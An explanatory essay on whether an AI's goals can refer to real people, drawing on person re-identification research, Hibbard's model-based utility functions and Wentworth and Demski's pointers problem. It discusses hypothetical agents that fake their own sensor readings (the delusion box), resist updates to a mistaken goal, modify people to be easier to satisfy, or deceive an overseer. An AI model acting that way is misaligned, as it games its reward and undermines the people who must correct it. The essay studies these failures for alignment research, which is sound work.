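# Person re-identification as evidence on whether an AI's goals can refer to real individuals

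## What re-identification is and how a goal could refer to a person

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence give a system a goal about a particular person. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of a goal whose value is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". An agent with this goal has to find John Smith among everything it knows about and judge his health. It can do one well and still fail at the other, as when a skilled doctor treats the wrong patient.

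Person re-identification (re-ID) is the branch of computer vision that tests something close to the first ability. Re-ID systems decide which stored images show the same person as a given image, usually across several cameras or after some time has passed. About twenty years of research has measured how often these systems pick the wrong person. The results are possible evidence on whether an AI's goals can refer to real individuals, but the strength of that evidence depends on how similar re-identifying a person is to having a goal that refers to one.

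### What makes a goal be about someone

A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. In the John Smith example, the number depends on a world model, which is the system's own model of its environment. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates world models with Google's self-driving car of the time. The car's sensors catalogued nearby roads, kerbs, traffic signals, cyclists and pedestrians, and its software matched these objects to a stored map to plan a route. Human engineers had designed most of this model and knew which part of it represented a pedestrian, so they could write rules about pedestrians directly.

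A system with a learned world model infers that model from its own observations and actions, and nobody knows beforehand what parts the model will have. An engineer who wants to write a goal about John Smith cannot refer to the part of the model that stands for him, because that part does not exist yet.

The engineer can supply a specification, which is a description of the thing the goal is about. For a person, Hibbard suggests a name and address, a physical description, images and other recordings. Once the AI has learned its model, an algorithm assigns the specification to one structure in it, and this assignment is the binding. The referent is the real person the specification is meant to pick out. The goal is about John Smith only if the specification is bound to a structure in the model and that structure keeps track of him.

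"The same man" can mean two things. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is exact resemblance, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time*, a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another is still one poker. Likewise, John Smith is one person at twenty and at sixty, though he may look quite different. Twins in matching coats are nearly identical qualitatively, but they are two people. Re-ID nominally aims at numerical identity. Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann (2016), in *Person Re-identification*, trace the notion to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who in 1961 defined re-identifying a thing as identifying it as numerically the same one that somebody met before.

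Camera images, however, can show only that a person looks like someone seen earlier. Kind (2021), in *Biometrics and the metaphysics of personal identity*, argues that recognition technology provides evidence that they are the same person, and that what makes them the same person is a separate question. In one of her cases, surgeons transplant a healthy brain into another accident victim's healthy body. Most people judge that the survivor is the person whose brain it is, while most biometric measures would pick the person whose body it is. Kind still thinks that biometrics gets the answer right in the vast majority of real cases, and brain transplants are unlikely to cause problems for a goal about John Smith's health. But the gap between evidence and identity matters in ordinary cases too, because every match is an inference from resemblance to identity, and a bad photograph can make that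 inference wrong.

### How a re-identification system works

Person re-identification grew out of efforts to track people and vehicles across several cameras. Zheng and colleagues trace the term's use in multi-camera tracking to a 2005 paper from the University of Amsterdam. They say re-identification became a separate field with a 2006 study that matched 44 people across three cameras using only visual cues. In 2014, researchers began training neural networks to compare pairs of images for this task.

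A typical system now works in four steps. First, a detector finds the people in the raw footage and crops a rectangle around each one. Second, a neural network turns each cropped image into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to lie close to the embeddings of other images of the same person. Third, the system compares the embedding of the query (the image of the person sought) with that of every image in the gallery (the stored set it searches). Fourth, it ranks the gallery images from most to least similar to the query. In *Evolution of ReID*, Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) define the best match as the gallery image *g* for which the distance *d*(*f*(*q*), *f*(*g*)) is smallest, where *q* is the query, *f* is the network, and *d* is a measure such as the straight-line distance between the two embeddings.

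*Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) lists video sequences and text descriptions as possible queries, in addition to photographs. This brings the query close to Hibbard's idea of a specification. The gallery then corresponds to the learned model, and the top-ranked match corresponds to the binding. An important difference is that a re-ID gallery already consists of pictures of single people, whereas a learned world model is not guaranteed to divide the world that way.

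Training teaches the network which differences between images matter. The usual data are images with labels that show who is in each, and training lowers a penalty, or loss. Ye and colleagues describe three widely used losses:

- The identity loss treats every person in the training set as a separate category and penalises the network for giving a low probability to the right one.
- The verification loss works on pairs. In its contrastive form it penalises distance between two images of one person, and it penalises closeness between images of two people until they are a set margin apart.
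- The triplet loss takes an anchor image, a second image of the same person and an image of somebody else. It is zero only when the same-person image is nearer to the anchor by at least the margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.3, the right person is at distance 0.5 from the anchor, and the wrong person is at 0.6. The triplet loss is 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2. If training increases the wrong person's distance to 0.9, the loss falls to zero. Most randomly chosen triplets are easy and contribute little to training, so researchers look for hard ones, in which a stranger resembles the anchor or the same person looks different. Many systems combine the triplet loss with the identity loss.

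After training, the system uses the embedding but not the categories. It is tested on people it has not seen before, which Zheng and colleagues contrast with ordinary image classification, where the test images fall into categories the network has seen. A re-ID network therefore learns a general way of comparing people rather than the identity of any particular person, and the query specifies whom to find. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to specify a person after a model has formed, but the comparison may depend on features of the places where the training images were taken. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how changes in viewpoint, background and lighting produce a domain shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system encounters in use.

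Re-ID also differs from detecting people, because it depends on what distinguishes one person from others rather than on what people have in common. An AI that can always tell people from objects may still be unable to tell John Smith from his brother.

The other neighbouring task is verification, in which a system checks whether someone is who they claim to be by comparing them with one enrolled person, as a phone does when it recognises its owner's face. Re-ID searches among many people, so it has more chances to make an error. If each comparison with a stranger has a 1% chance of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a search through 100 strangers produces at least one false match about 63% of the time. An agent that looks for John Smith in a model of a whole city has to do this kind of search, so a low error rate on single comparisons would be weak evidence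 that it could find him.

### How researchers score a ranking

The simplest score is Rank-1, the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right individual. Rank-5 and Rank-10 are the shares of queries with a correct image anywhere in the first five or ten results.

Rank-1 depends only on the top-ranked image. A gallery often holds many images of the person sought, and mean average precision (mAP) accounts for all of them. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) gives the standard formula. The precision at each correct image's rank is the share of images down to that rank that are correct. A query's average precision is the mean of these values, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

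Take a gallery of five images, two of which show John Smith, and suppose the system ranks those two first and fourth. At rank 1, one image out of one is correct. At rank 4, two out of four are. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Had the system ranked them first and second, the result would be (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1. Rank-1 counts both rankings as complete successes. (Some evaluation code measures the area under a curve of precision against recall instead, which gives about 0.71 for the ranking that scored 0.75 here.)

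Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Person Re-identification*, adopted mAP for this reason when they built Market-1501, a benchmark with images of 1,501 people from six cameras outside a campus supermarket. Each query has on average 14.8 correct images from other cameras, so a system could find one easy image and miss the rest. The score excludes images of the same person from the query's own camera, so it tests recognition across views, which is harder and more useful to measure. For a goal about John Smith, mAP is arguably the more informative of the two scores, since the agent has to recognize him in all his appearances and not only the one that most resembles the photograph.

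### Closed sets, open sets and two kinds of error

Neither score measures what happens when the person sought is not in the gallery. Most re-ID tests use a closed set, in which the person is certain to be there. Ye and colleagues list this among the standard assumptions of what they call closed-world research, along with clean labels and ready-made crops. The evaluation routine of Torchreid, a software library for re-ID, likewise skips queries whose identity does not appear in the gallery. A closed-set system always returns somebody, so if John Smith has left the country, it ranks first the stranger who looks most like him.

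In an open-set test the person may be absent, so the system must be able to return no match. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) describes the common rule, which is to accept the highest-scoring person if the score passes a threshold and otherwise reject the query. The system can then accept the wrong person (a false match) or fail to accept the right one (a missed match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so neither error rate is very informative without the other.

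Yao and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepts 1% of queries from people outside the gallery, and then measure how often it fails to identify people who are in it. They simulate absent people by treating a random 20% of the gallery identities as missing, and average the results over ten such draws. They also point out that strangers score highly against some enrolled people, so using one threshold for everybody can produce a disproportionate number of false matches to those people. *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) likewise separates how well a system decides whether a person is enrolled from how accurately it names people who are.

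If an agent acts on its matches, a missed match leaves John Smith without help. A false match also leaves him without help, and it directs the agent's efforts at a stranger.

### Three ways a goal can lose its person

A goal about John Smith can fail to refer to the real person for three separate reasons, and a test that rules out one may not rule out the other two.

The learned model may not represent John Smith as an individual. A system that predicts foot traffic might need only the number of people on each street, without representing any one of them. A model might also use a single structure for John Smith and his brother together. In either case a more detailed description doesn't help, because nothing in the model matches him alone. Hibbard allows for this, and says the agent may then fail or may keep learning in case a match appears. The nearest equivalent in re-ID is a detection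 failure. When Zheng and colleagues built Market-1501, they compared automatic crops with hand-drawn ones, and labelled an automatic crop a "distractor" if its overlap with the hand-drawn crop was less than 20% of their combined area. A person the detector misses altogether never enters the gallery, so a better embedding can't find him.

The model may instead represent John Smith well while the matching algorithm matches the specification to somebody else, such as a namesake or a man who looks like the photographs. Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may fit several structures at once. Choosing the wrong person corresponds to a false match in re-ID. Re-ID is most informative about this failure, since Rank-1 and mAP both measure how often the wrong person outranks the right one. The error could be hard to notice from outside, because the agent would still behave competently and improve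 the health of the person it had mistaken for John Smith.

Finally, a binding that is correct at first may not last. John Smith may grow a beard, age, or go away for a year. The system may also keep revising its model, and it may split, merge or rebuild the structure that used to represent him. Hibbard expects that bindings may change in agents that keep learning. Re-ID research partly covers changes in the person. The dataset paper *CHIRLA* (2025), for instance, stresses the case of someone who leaves the scene and reappears after a significant amount of time. The standard test provides much less evidence about changes in the model, because the network stays fixed while researchers score it.

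### Three views on what recognition can settle

Writers on goals of this kind disagree about how far recognition can determine what the goal refers to. Hibbard holds that a sufficiently good description matched to a well-learned model is enough, at least for agents that humans design to act in the physical world. A second view, which draws on the concerns of *Stable Pointers to Value II*, is that a recogniser is only a proxy for the person, so an agent may learn to satisfy the recogniser without doing anything for John Smith. A third is that the system should identify a person by his history or by the channel through which he affects it, not by his appearance. For example, *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes using the model to work out what policy, or rule for choosing actions, the system's human operator is following.

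## The view that matching a description to the learned model is enough

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to stop agents from deceiving themselves, so he proposed defining their goals through a learned model. This requires matching descriptions to people, but he was not trying to explain how a goal could refer to a person. That may be why he worked out some parts of the proposal in mathematical detail and said very little about the matching.

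### The delusion problem

Suppose an agent's goal is a good reading on John Smith's health monitor. The agent could treat him, or it could feed its own sensors a recording of a good reading, which is probably easier. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised this shortcut as a "delusion box", a program that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them.

They argued that a reinforcement learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as possible, would use the box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from acting honestly, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because a working box always delivers a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). If *r* is 0.8 and *P* is 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9 and leaving it alone at most 0.82, so the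 agent uses it. For any *r* below 1, the agent can explore until *P* is close enough to 1 that using the box is better.

Hibbard starts his answer with how people avoid this trap. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model, not on anything he can currently see. He wants the dogs to be well, so he also has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

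An agent can do the same in two steps. It first infers a model *q* from *h*, the history of its actions and observations. Hibbard chooses the single most probable program, giving shorter programs a higher probability at the outset. The agent then computes utility from the model:

*u*(*h*) = Σ*z* *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, and so one account of what has happened in the world, including the parts the agent cannot see. *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) is the probability of that account given everything the agent has done and observed, and *u*(*h*, *z*) is the utility if the account is true. The sum runs over all possible accounts. If the accounts in which John Smith is healthy have a total probability of 0.7, the utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Faking the monitor would not raise this number, because the history includes the agent's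 own actions, and a reading the agent produced itself is not evidence about John Smith.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, find the argument convincing because the reward signal does not appear in the quantity that such an agent maximises. The main drawback they see is that somebody has to write the utility function, usually in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world. They think this may be very hard if that representation is opaque, as in a neural network.

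### A specification that finds its variable

Hibbard shows how a specification could overcome this difficulty in a very small world. The world has three on-off variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. Sensor *o* shows the agent *s*, sensor *p* shows it *v*, and neither shows it *r*. The delusion box is a switch that lets the agent replace both readings with values it chooses. The designer writes the goal before the agent learns anything. Utility is 1 when the agent sets its action variable equal to whichever variable neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise.

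At each step *r* takes the value that *s* had one step earlier, and *v* takes the earlier value of *r*. The variable *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. During a training period, the agent sees its two readings repeat every seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combined states, so they cannot produce a seven-step cycle on their own. The cycle also continues from the correct position after the agent has overridden its sensors for a few steps, so something in the world must be storing that position. The simplest explanation has a third variable. Hibbard checked this with a program that tried 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence.

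The agent's model now contains exactly one variable that neither sensor shows, and the specification binds to it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calculates that the agent will estimate this variable correctly 99% of the time if it keeps watching the real readings and 50% of the time if it leaves the delusion box on, so it leaves the box off. (By his equations, the hidden variable repeats what sensor *o* showed one step earlier, so the agent could do better than 99%, but it would still leave the box off.) In a second example, the agent can see the relevant variable but has to predict it, and its accuracy is 87.5% with the box off and 50% with it on.

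This is a success for binding, because a description written in advance picks out something that the designer never labelled and the agent never sees. But the example is easier than the case of John Smith in two ways. Only one variable fits the description, whereas a model of a city would contain many men who roughly fit his. The toy goal also rewards accurate estimates directly, whereas knowing more about John Smith serves a goal about his health only if it leads the agent to choose better treatment. The agent would usually still have a reason to watch him, though a less direct one. Hibbard notes that this reason depends on the world being partly unpredictable, since an agent that could predict everything would gain nothing from further observation.

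### What the proposal leaves to the matching algorithm

Hibbard concedes that even this small world might have contained no unobserved variable, or more than one, in which case the specification would have failed. He replies that people who can build such complex agents will probably know enough about the agents' environment to make valid assumptions, and can write specifications flexible enough to find a match. He thinks a goal of this kind would be impossible if designers knew nothing about the environment. The physical world is an intermediate case, because designers at least know that it contains people.

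He also points out that humans seem to work this way. We learn models of the world and then bind structures in them, such as our representations of our mothers, to our motivations. This is good evidence that a learned model is compatible with a goal about one individual. It is weaker evidence for specifications, because a child becomes attached to its mother through contact with her, not by starting with a file containing her name, address and photograph. That is closer to identifying a person by history or channel.

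The appeal to flexibility also has a drawback, because looser matching reduces missed matches but produces more false ones, just as a lower threshold does in re-ID. A specification that requires an exact match to a ten-year-old photograph of John Smith may match nobody. If the designers loosen it to allow for grey hair, a beard and some extra weight, it may begin to match his brother.

Hibbard assumes that the agent will include a suitable matching algorithm. He doesn't describe one, and says only that there is active research on recognising people and objects. His proofs rely on the same assumption. For example, his proof that an agent can compute its utility function in finite time assumes nothing about the matching algorithm except that it always halts, perhaps without finding a match, so the proof would hold even if the algorithm chose the wrong person. The reliability of the whole proposal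 therefore depends on a field of research that includes re-ID, and results from that field are a fair test of the assumption.

### From one person to everyone

Hibbard wanted an AI that serves all of humanity, and his first design relied entirely on recognition. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that relatively simple machines should learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them.

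He later abandoned this in two stages. Hibbard (2006), in an email of 7 June, rejected the hard-wiring and said that a machine should keep relearning how to recognise humans and their emotions. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledged a deeper error: the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Even a machine that recognised every person and emotion perfectly would have had a reason to do this.

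The replacement came the same year, when Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, described an agent with two stages. The first-stage agent only learns a model of the world and cannot act. Surrogate agents act in its place, one for each person, and each of them talks with its own person and with nobody else. Since no surrogate learns about more than one person, Hibbard argues that none can build the kind of model of society that would make it dangerous. The second-stage agent takes over the finished model and acts on the world. Its utility for a possible future *z*′ is

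*U*(*z*′) = (1/|*D*|) Σ*d*∈*D* *f*(*u**d*(*h**d*(*z*′)))

*D* is the designers' list of all the humans alive when the second-stage agent starts, and |*D*| is the number of people on it. For each person *d*, *h**d*(*z*′) is the life that *d* leads in that future, and *u**d* scores that life between 0 and 1 according to *d*'s present values. The function *f* rises more steeply at low scores than at high ones, so the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off.

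To obtain the scores, the agent lets its model of each person explore an interactive simulation of the future and asks that model for a number. For young children, it can ask the models of their parents. Hibbard acknowledges that imagining a life is different from living it, and says he cannot prove that the agent would avoid all unintended behaviour.

The agent judges people's future lives by their present values to avoid the error in the 2001 proposal. If it used their future values, it could raise its score by changing the people. The list contains only people alive at the start for a similar reason, since the agent could otherwise create new people who were easy to please. But Hibbard would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to humanity's outdated values, so the agent periodically relearns its model and everyone's values. It could also update *D*, and he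 suggests that the people on the previous list should decide by consensus who counts as human on the next one.

In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compares this design with the one in *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI. He finds the ideas very similar and sees this as a form of vindication. Russell writes that a machine could in principle learn billions of preference models, one for each person on Earth, and suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Any system that has a separate model of each person's preferences must keep each model matched to the right person, so the difficulties below also apply to designs other than Hibbard's.

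### When one person's values judge another's life

Person *d* appears twice in each term of the sum, as the judge and as the person whose life is being judged. The judge is *d* as they are now, but the life may be decades in the future, so the agent has to work out which future person is *d*. This is re-identification over time, done inside a model rather than across a set of cameras.

Matching people to the model may be easy within one simulated future. If the model has a lasting structure for each person, the agent only has to follow that structure forward. Matching becomes harder when the agent relearns its model, which Hibbard says might happen at every time step. A new model may divide up the world differently, so the agent has to find everyone on the list again. With eight billion people and an error rate of one in a million, each relearning would misidentify about 8,000 people.

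The surrogates could also introduce errors earlier. Suppose Ann and Ben share a flat and each starts talking to the other's surrogate. If neither surrogate detects the switch, the model may store each person's values under the other's name.

Suppose Ann likes solitude and Ben likes company. Each rates the kind of life they like at 0.9 and the other kind at 0.2. Plan X gives Ann solitude and Ben company, and Plan Y does the reverse. With the right pairing (and leaving out *f* for simplicity), Plan X scores 0.9 and Plan Y scores 0.2. After the swap, the agent scores Ben's life by Ann's values and Ann's life by Ben's, so Plan X scores 0.2 and Plan Y scores 0.9. The agent therefore carries out Plan Y, and both people get a life that they rate at 0.2.

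Some confusions do no harm. If the agent swaps two people's names but keeps each person's values with that person's life, the sum has the same terms as before. Swapping their values is also harmless if both people want the same things. Wrong pairings therefore don't undermine what is probably Hibbard's most important claim, that the agent would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction a score close to the minimum. They mainly threaten what the scheme offers to individuals, especially people with unusual wishes.

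As the modelled Ann explored the future, she might notice that the life in front of her was Ben's. In Hibbard's procedure she can only respond with a number, so she couldn't tell the agent. Asking her whether the life was hers would catch some swaps and take little extra work.

Leaving a person out or counting one twice distorts the average in a different way. Suppose Ann would rate her life at 0.9 under Plan X and 0.5 under Plan Y, while Ben would rate his at 0.3 under Plan X and 0.8 under Plan Y.

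| People in the average | Plan X | Plan Y | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, once each | 0.60 | 0.65 | Plan Y |
| Ann only (Ben omitted) | 0.90 | 0.50 | Plan X |
| Ann twice, Ben once | 0.70 | 0.60 | Plan X |

Both errors reverse the choice, but omission is worse for Ben. An agent that counts Ann twice still loses something by harming him, while an agent that omits him loses nothing unless Ann cares about him.

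Updating the list by consensus would help with omissions, since Ben's neighbours would presumably agree that he is human and belongs on it. It would not fix a swap, because a list with swapped values still has the right people on it, and the consensus is only about who counts as a person, not which person is which.

A related problem arises when the agent cannot find someone in a possible future. Hibbard gives the dead a score of 0 instead of removing them from the list, because removal would let the agent gain from the deaths of discontented people. The designers would need a similar rule for people the agent has lost track of. Suppose Ann's score is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2, for an average of 0.55. If the agent drops people it cannot find, losing Ben raises the average to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to lose him. If it scores them as 0, losing Ben lowers the average to 0.45, so the agent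 has a reason to keep him easy to recognise, even if he would rather move away and change his appearance. The second rule seems safer, but it unintentionally makes Ben's recognisability part of the agent's goal.

### The defence from general competence

The best general reply is that these are all ordinary mistakes about the world, which an agent capable enough to be worth worrying about would correct. Hibbard made this kind of argument in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) against Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI with the values Hibbard had proposed in 2001 would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that it was contradictory to assume an AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot distinguish a smiley face from a human one. He added that face recognition systems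 were already doing well at identifying specific people in video surveillance.

The defence is stronger for individuals than for smiles. Whether a drawing counts as a smile depends partly on what people want the word to cover, but which man stood in front of the camera is a fact about the past that a good enough model of the world would contain. Suppose the agent mistakes John Smith's brother Peter for John. It will expect Peter to answer to John's name, live at John's address and have John's blood group. These expectations will fail, and a learning agent uses such failures to improve its model. The agent also has reasons unrelated to John to want an accurate model. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head.

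The argument works when the error lies in the model, but it is much less convincing when the model is right and the binding procedure is wrong. Suppose the procedure compares the photographs in the specification with every man in the model and selects the closest match. The photographs are ten years old, and Peter, who is younger, now looks more like them than John does. The agent may know everything relevant, including which brother is John, which brother posed for the photographs and whom the designers had in mind. Its beliefs are all true, so none of its expectations fail. But it computes its utility from Peter's health, and greater intelligence only makes it better at keeping Peter healthy.

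In an email of 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, but doubted whether it would classify them as its designers wanted, since many different rules fit the same training examples. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates how many rules are possible. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and 2 raised to that number ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". Similarly, photographs of John Smith fit both the rule "this man" and the rule "whoever looks like this". The two rules give different answers only when a lookalike such as Peter appears.

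One of Hibbard's own theorems suggests that the agent would not repair the faulty procedure. He proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it changes its program only for a strict improvement and nothing in its environment can read or alter that program. This is because the agent judges every proposed change by its current utility function. Suppose Peter has a 95% chance of staying healthy if the agent keeps caring for him, and a 70% chance if it turns its attention to John. The current function counts only Peter, so the change would lower expected utility by 0.25 and the agent rejects it. Hibbard meant the theorem to reassure readers that agents would not rewrite their goals to enjoy delusions, but it also implies that an agent would keep a mistaken goal.

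Whether the agent resists choosing a new structure depends on what the designers count as part of the utility function. If the function is "the health of this structure in the model", choosing a new structure changes the function, and the agent will resist. If it is "the health of whoever the procedure selects in the latest model", choosing again is part of pursuing the same goal. Hibbard favours something like the second version. He recognises that an agent might try to delete such updates to protect its current goal. As remedies, he suggests a long period of learning before the agent acts, or an agent that studies its own record and learns to predict the scores its updated function will assign, so that it has no reason to resist the updates.

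Both remedies leave the procedure in place, so their success depends on it. A procedure that selects the closest resemblance may keep selecting Peter however accurate the model becomes, while one that selects the man who posed for the photographs will select John once the model includes the fact that he posed. A standard re-ID system selects the closest resemblance, regardless of what else is known about the people involved. Its error rates are therefore better evidence about faulty binding procedures, which competence alone does not fix, than about faulty models, which competence often does fix.

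Hibbard's most careful statement of the defence includes a condition that covers this case. In an email of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as humans do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans", so something has to reward the agent for classifying correctly. In an email of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) quotes a design of his from 2004 in which the people the machine currently recognises provide that reward, by agreeing or disagreeing with its judgements about who is human and who is happy.

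For a goal about John Smith, this would mean letting his wife, his doctor and John himself correct the binding. In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard relied on a nearly unanimous consensus about what counts as a human. Most people have never met John Smith, so there is no such consensus about which man he is, but those who know him well would rarely disagree. This seems to be the most promising version of the view, though designers would have to provide more than a good description and a capable agent. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would also have to recognise agreement, and might learn to produce something that merely resembles it, which is the worry that a recogniser is only a proxy.

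## The view that a recogniser is only a proxy for the person

John Smith's wife wants him to be well. A convincing picture of him looking well would not fulfil that wish, even if it fooled her. A recogniser is any component that judges whether someone is John and whether he is healthy. Its judgements usually agree with the facts, but an agent that aims for a favourable judgement may do nothing for John.

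The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Abram Demski have developed this worry in some detail. Wentworth asks what in a machine's model could correspond to a person's concern for John, and Demski asks whether examples can teach a machine the right correspondence.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they cannot observe directly. Eyes receive light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people from it. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is inferred rather than observed. John's health is a latent variable in his wife's model of the world. She estimates it from his appetite, his colour and what the doctor tells her, and she may be wrong.

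Wentworth represents a person as an agent that chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]. *X* stands for the variables in the person's model, and do(*a*) means taking that action. The expectation is the person's own estimate, but *u* depends on the true values of the variables. Wentworth's example is someone who went missing ten years ago. If John had gone missing, his wife could still want him to be living happily somewhere, even if she never found out whether he was.

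The pointers problem is to work out which variables in an AI's own model, if any, correspond to the latent variables that a person cares about, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy, because ghosts don't exist. In other cases the person has never estimated the variable, because nobody thinks about every stranger whose happiness they would value.

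The AI could avoid translation by adopting the person's model, but then it would predict the world as badly as the person does. If it keeps its own, better model, the things the person's utility function takes as inputs may not exist in that model.

Watching people's behaviour does not solve the problem either, because their behaviour depends only on their estimates. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) restates the difficulty in two parts. Many sets of values fit the same behaviour, although prior information about a person can make some more probable. The AI must also extend what it has learned to outcomes about which the person has communicated nothing. For example, years of devoted care by John's wife fit both "she cares about John" and "she cares about the man who lives at her address", and these would predict different behaviour only if John moved out.

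### How much of this applies to John Smith

The goal "John Smith is healthy" depends on two latent variables, who John Smith is and what condition he is in. The pointers problem is probably less severe for his identity than for his condition.

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables do correspond to patterns in the world. An alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees. John is a good candidate for such a pattern too, because he has one continuous body, and a scar or blood group observed on Monday helps predict what a doctor will find on Friday. A structure that tracks him would be somewhat useful in a detailed model of his town.

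John's health is harder to refer to than John himself. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) uses the example of depression. People talk about depression as a single condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might represent all of these phenomena and have no variable for depression. Similarly, it could represent John's blood pressure, pain, mobility and so on without a variable for his health, and there is no agreed way to combine them into one. Re-ID research offers no evidence on whether an AI's goals can refer to health.

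Demski suggests that the AI should use whichever model tracks the truth best according to the person's own beliefs. John's wife can believe that a good doctor knows better than she does whether John is ill, and she could come to believe the same of an AI. She needs the AI's estimate to correlate with John's real condition. If designers aimed instead to make the AI's estimate agree with hers, the AI could achieve this by deceiving her. The suggestion leaves open how she could know that the correlation holds in cases she cannot check.

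A review published with *The Pointers Problem* sketches a more formal answer. The designers fix a coarse model, which for this goal might have the states "John well" and "John ill" and some rules for moving between them. Each detailed hypothesis the AI considers must come with a map from its states to the coarse ones that respects those rules. The AI computes utility from the coarse state, so the goal keeps its meaning when the AI changes its hypothesis. The reviewer leaves open what happens when no observation can distinguish two hypotheses. A goal about an individual has a further difficulty. John's brother Peter falls ill and recovers by much the same rules, so a map that tracks Peter's health could also meet the conditions, unless the coarse model included something true only of John.

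### Moving the goal from the sensor to the model

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers how an AI could learn a goal, such as building a bridge, from examples. In the simplest design, a neural network learns to distinguish camera footage of successful bridge-building from everything else, and the agent acts so that the network classifies its camera footage as a success. The agent can achieve this by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can add footage of that trick as a negative example, but they cannot foresee every trick, and the agent may keep learning after the network has stopped.

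A better design separates prediction from the goal. The AI learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well, and a classifier learns from labelled examples which states of that model count as success. This resembles Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from the learned model, except that his proposal uses a written description instead of labelled examples.

As in Hibbard's proposal, a goal defined on the AI's world model need not reward fooling a sensor. The classifier should reject a new way of fooling a sensor even if no training example included it. If the AI later revises its world model, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

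This is a good reply to the simplest version of the proxy worry. But it assumes the classifier has learned to pick out John's health from the model's states, and Demski argues that labelled examples cannot guarantee this.

### A rule that fits every label

Somebody has to label the examples, and a sufficiently detailed model of the world will include that person and the labels. The classifier might therefore learn the rule "situations that were recorded for this system and labelled 'John is healthy'" instead of the intended rule, "John is healthy". Demski points out that the unwanted rule will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended one. More negative examples cannot rule it out, because it matches whatever label each example is given.

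The same problem arises when a system learns to recognise John. Suppose a clerk labels 200 photographs and twice mistakes Peter for him. The rule "this is John" fits 198 labels, while "the clerk labelled this as John" fits all 200. A learner that prefers simple rules might still choose the first, despite the two errors. If it assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, it needs about 16 extra bits to describe the labels using the first rule. It will therefore prefer the second rule if that rule takes fewer than 16 bits more to describe than the first. With 20,000 labels and the same error rate, the threshold rises to about 1,600 bits, so more data of the same quality favours the unwanted second rule. If the clerk makes no mistakes, both rules fit equally well and the learner chooses the simpler one.

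One commenter asked Demski whether this was like overfitting, as when a system trained in a green room learns that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. The two problems differ because designers can correct the piano error by adding examples from a blue room. Another commenter described a related rule that defines success as whatever causes a person to apply the label. An agent following that rule would look for whatever was most likely to make the clerk write "healthy", and might pay more attention to the clerk than to John.

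A standard re-ID network receives only cropped images. It can learn a clerk's habitual mistakes, but it has no model of the clerk or of its own training. So high re-ID scores are no evidence that a system that models both would avoid the unwanted rule.

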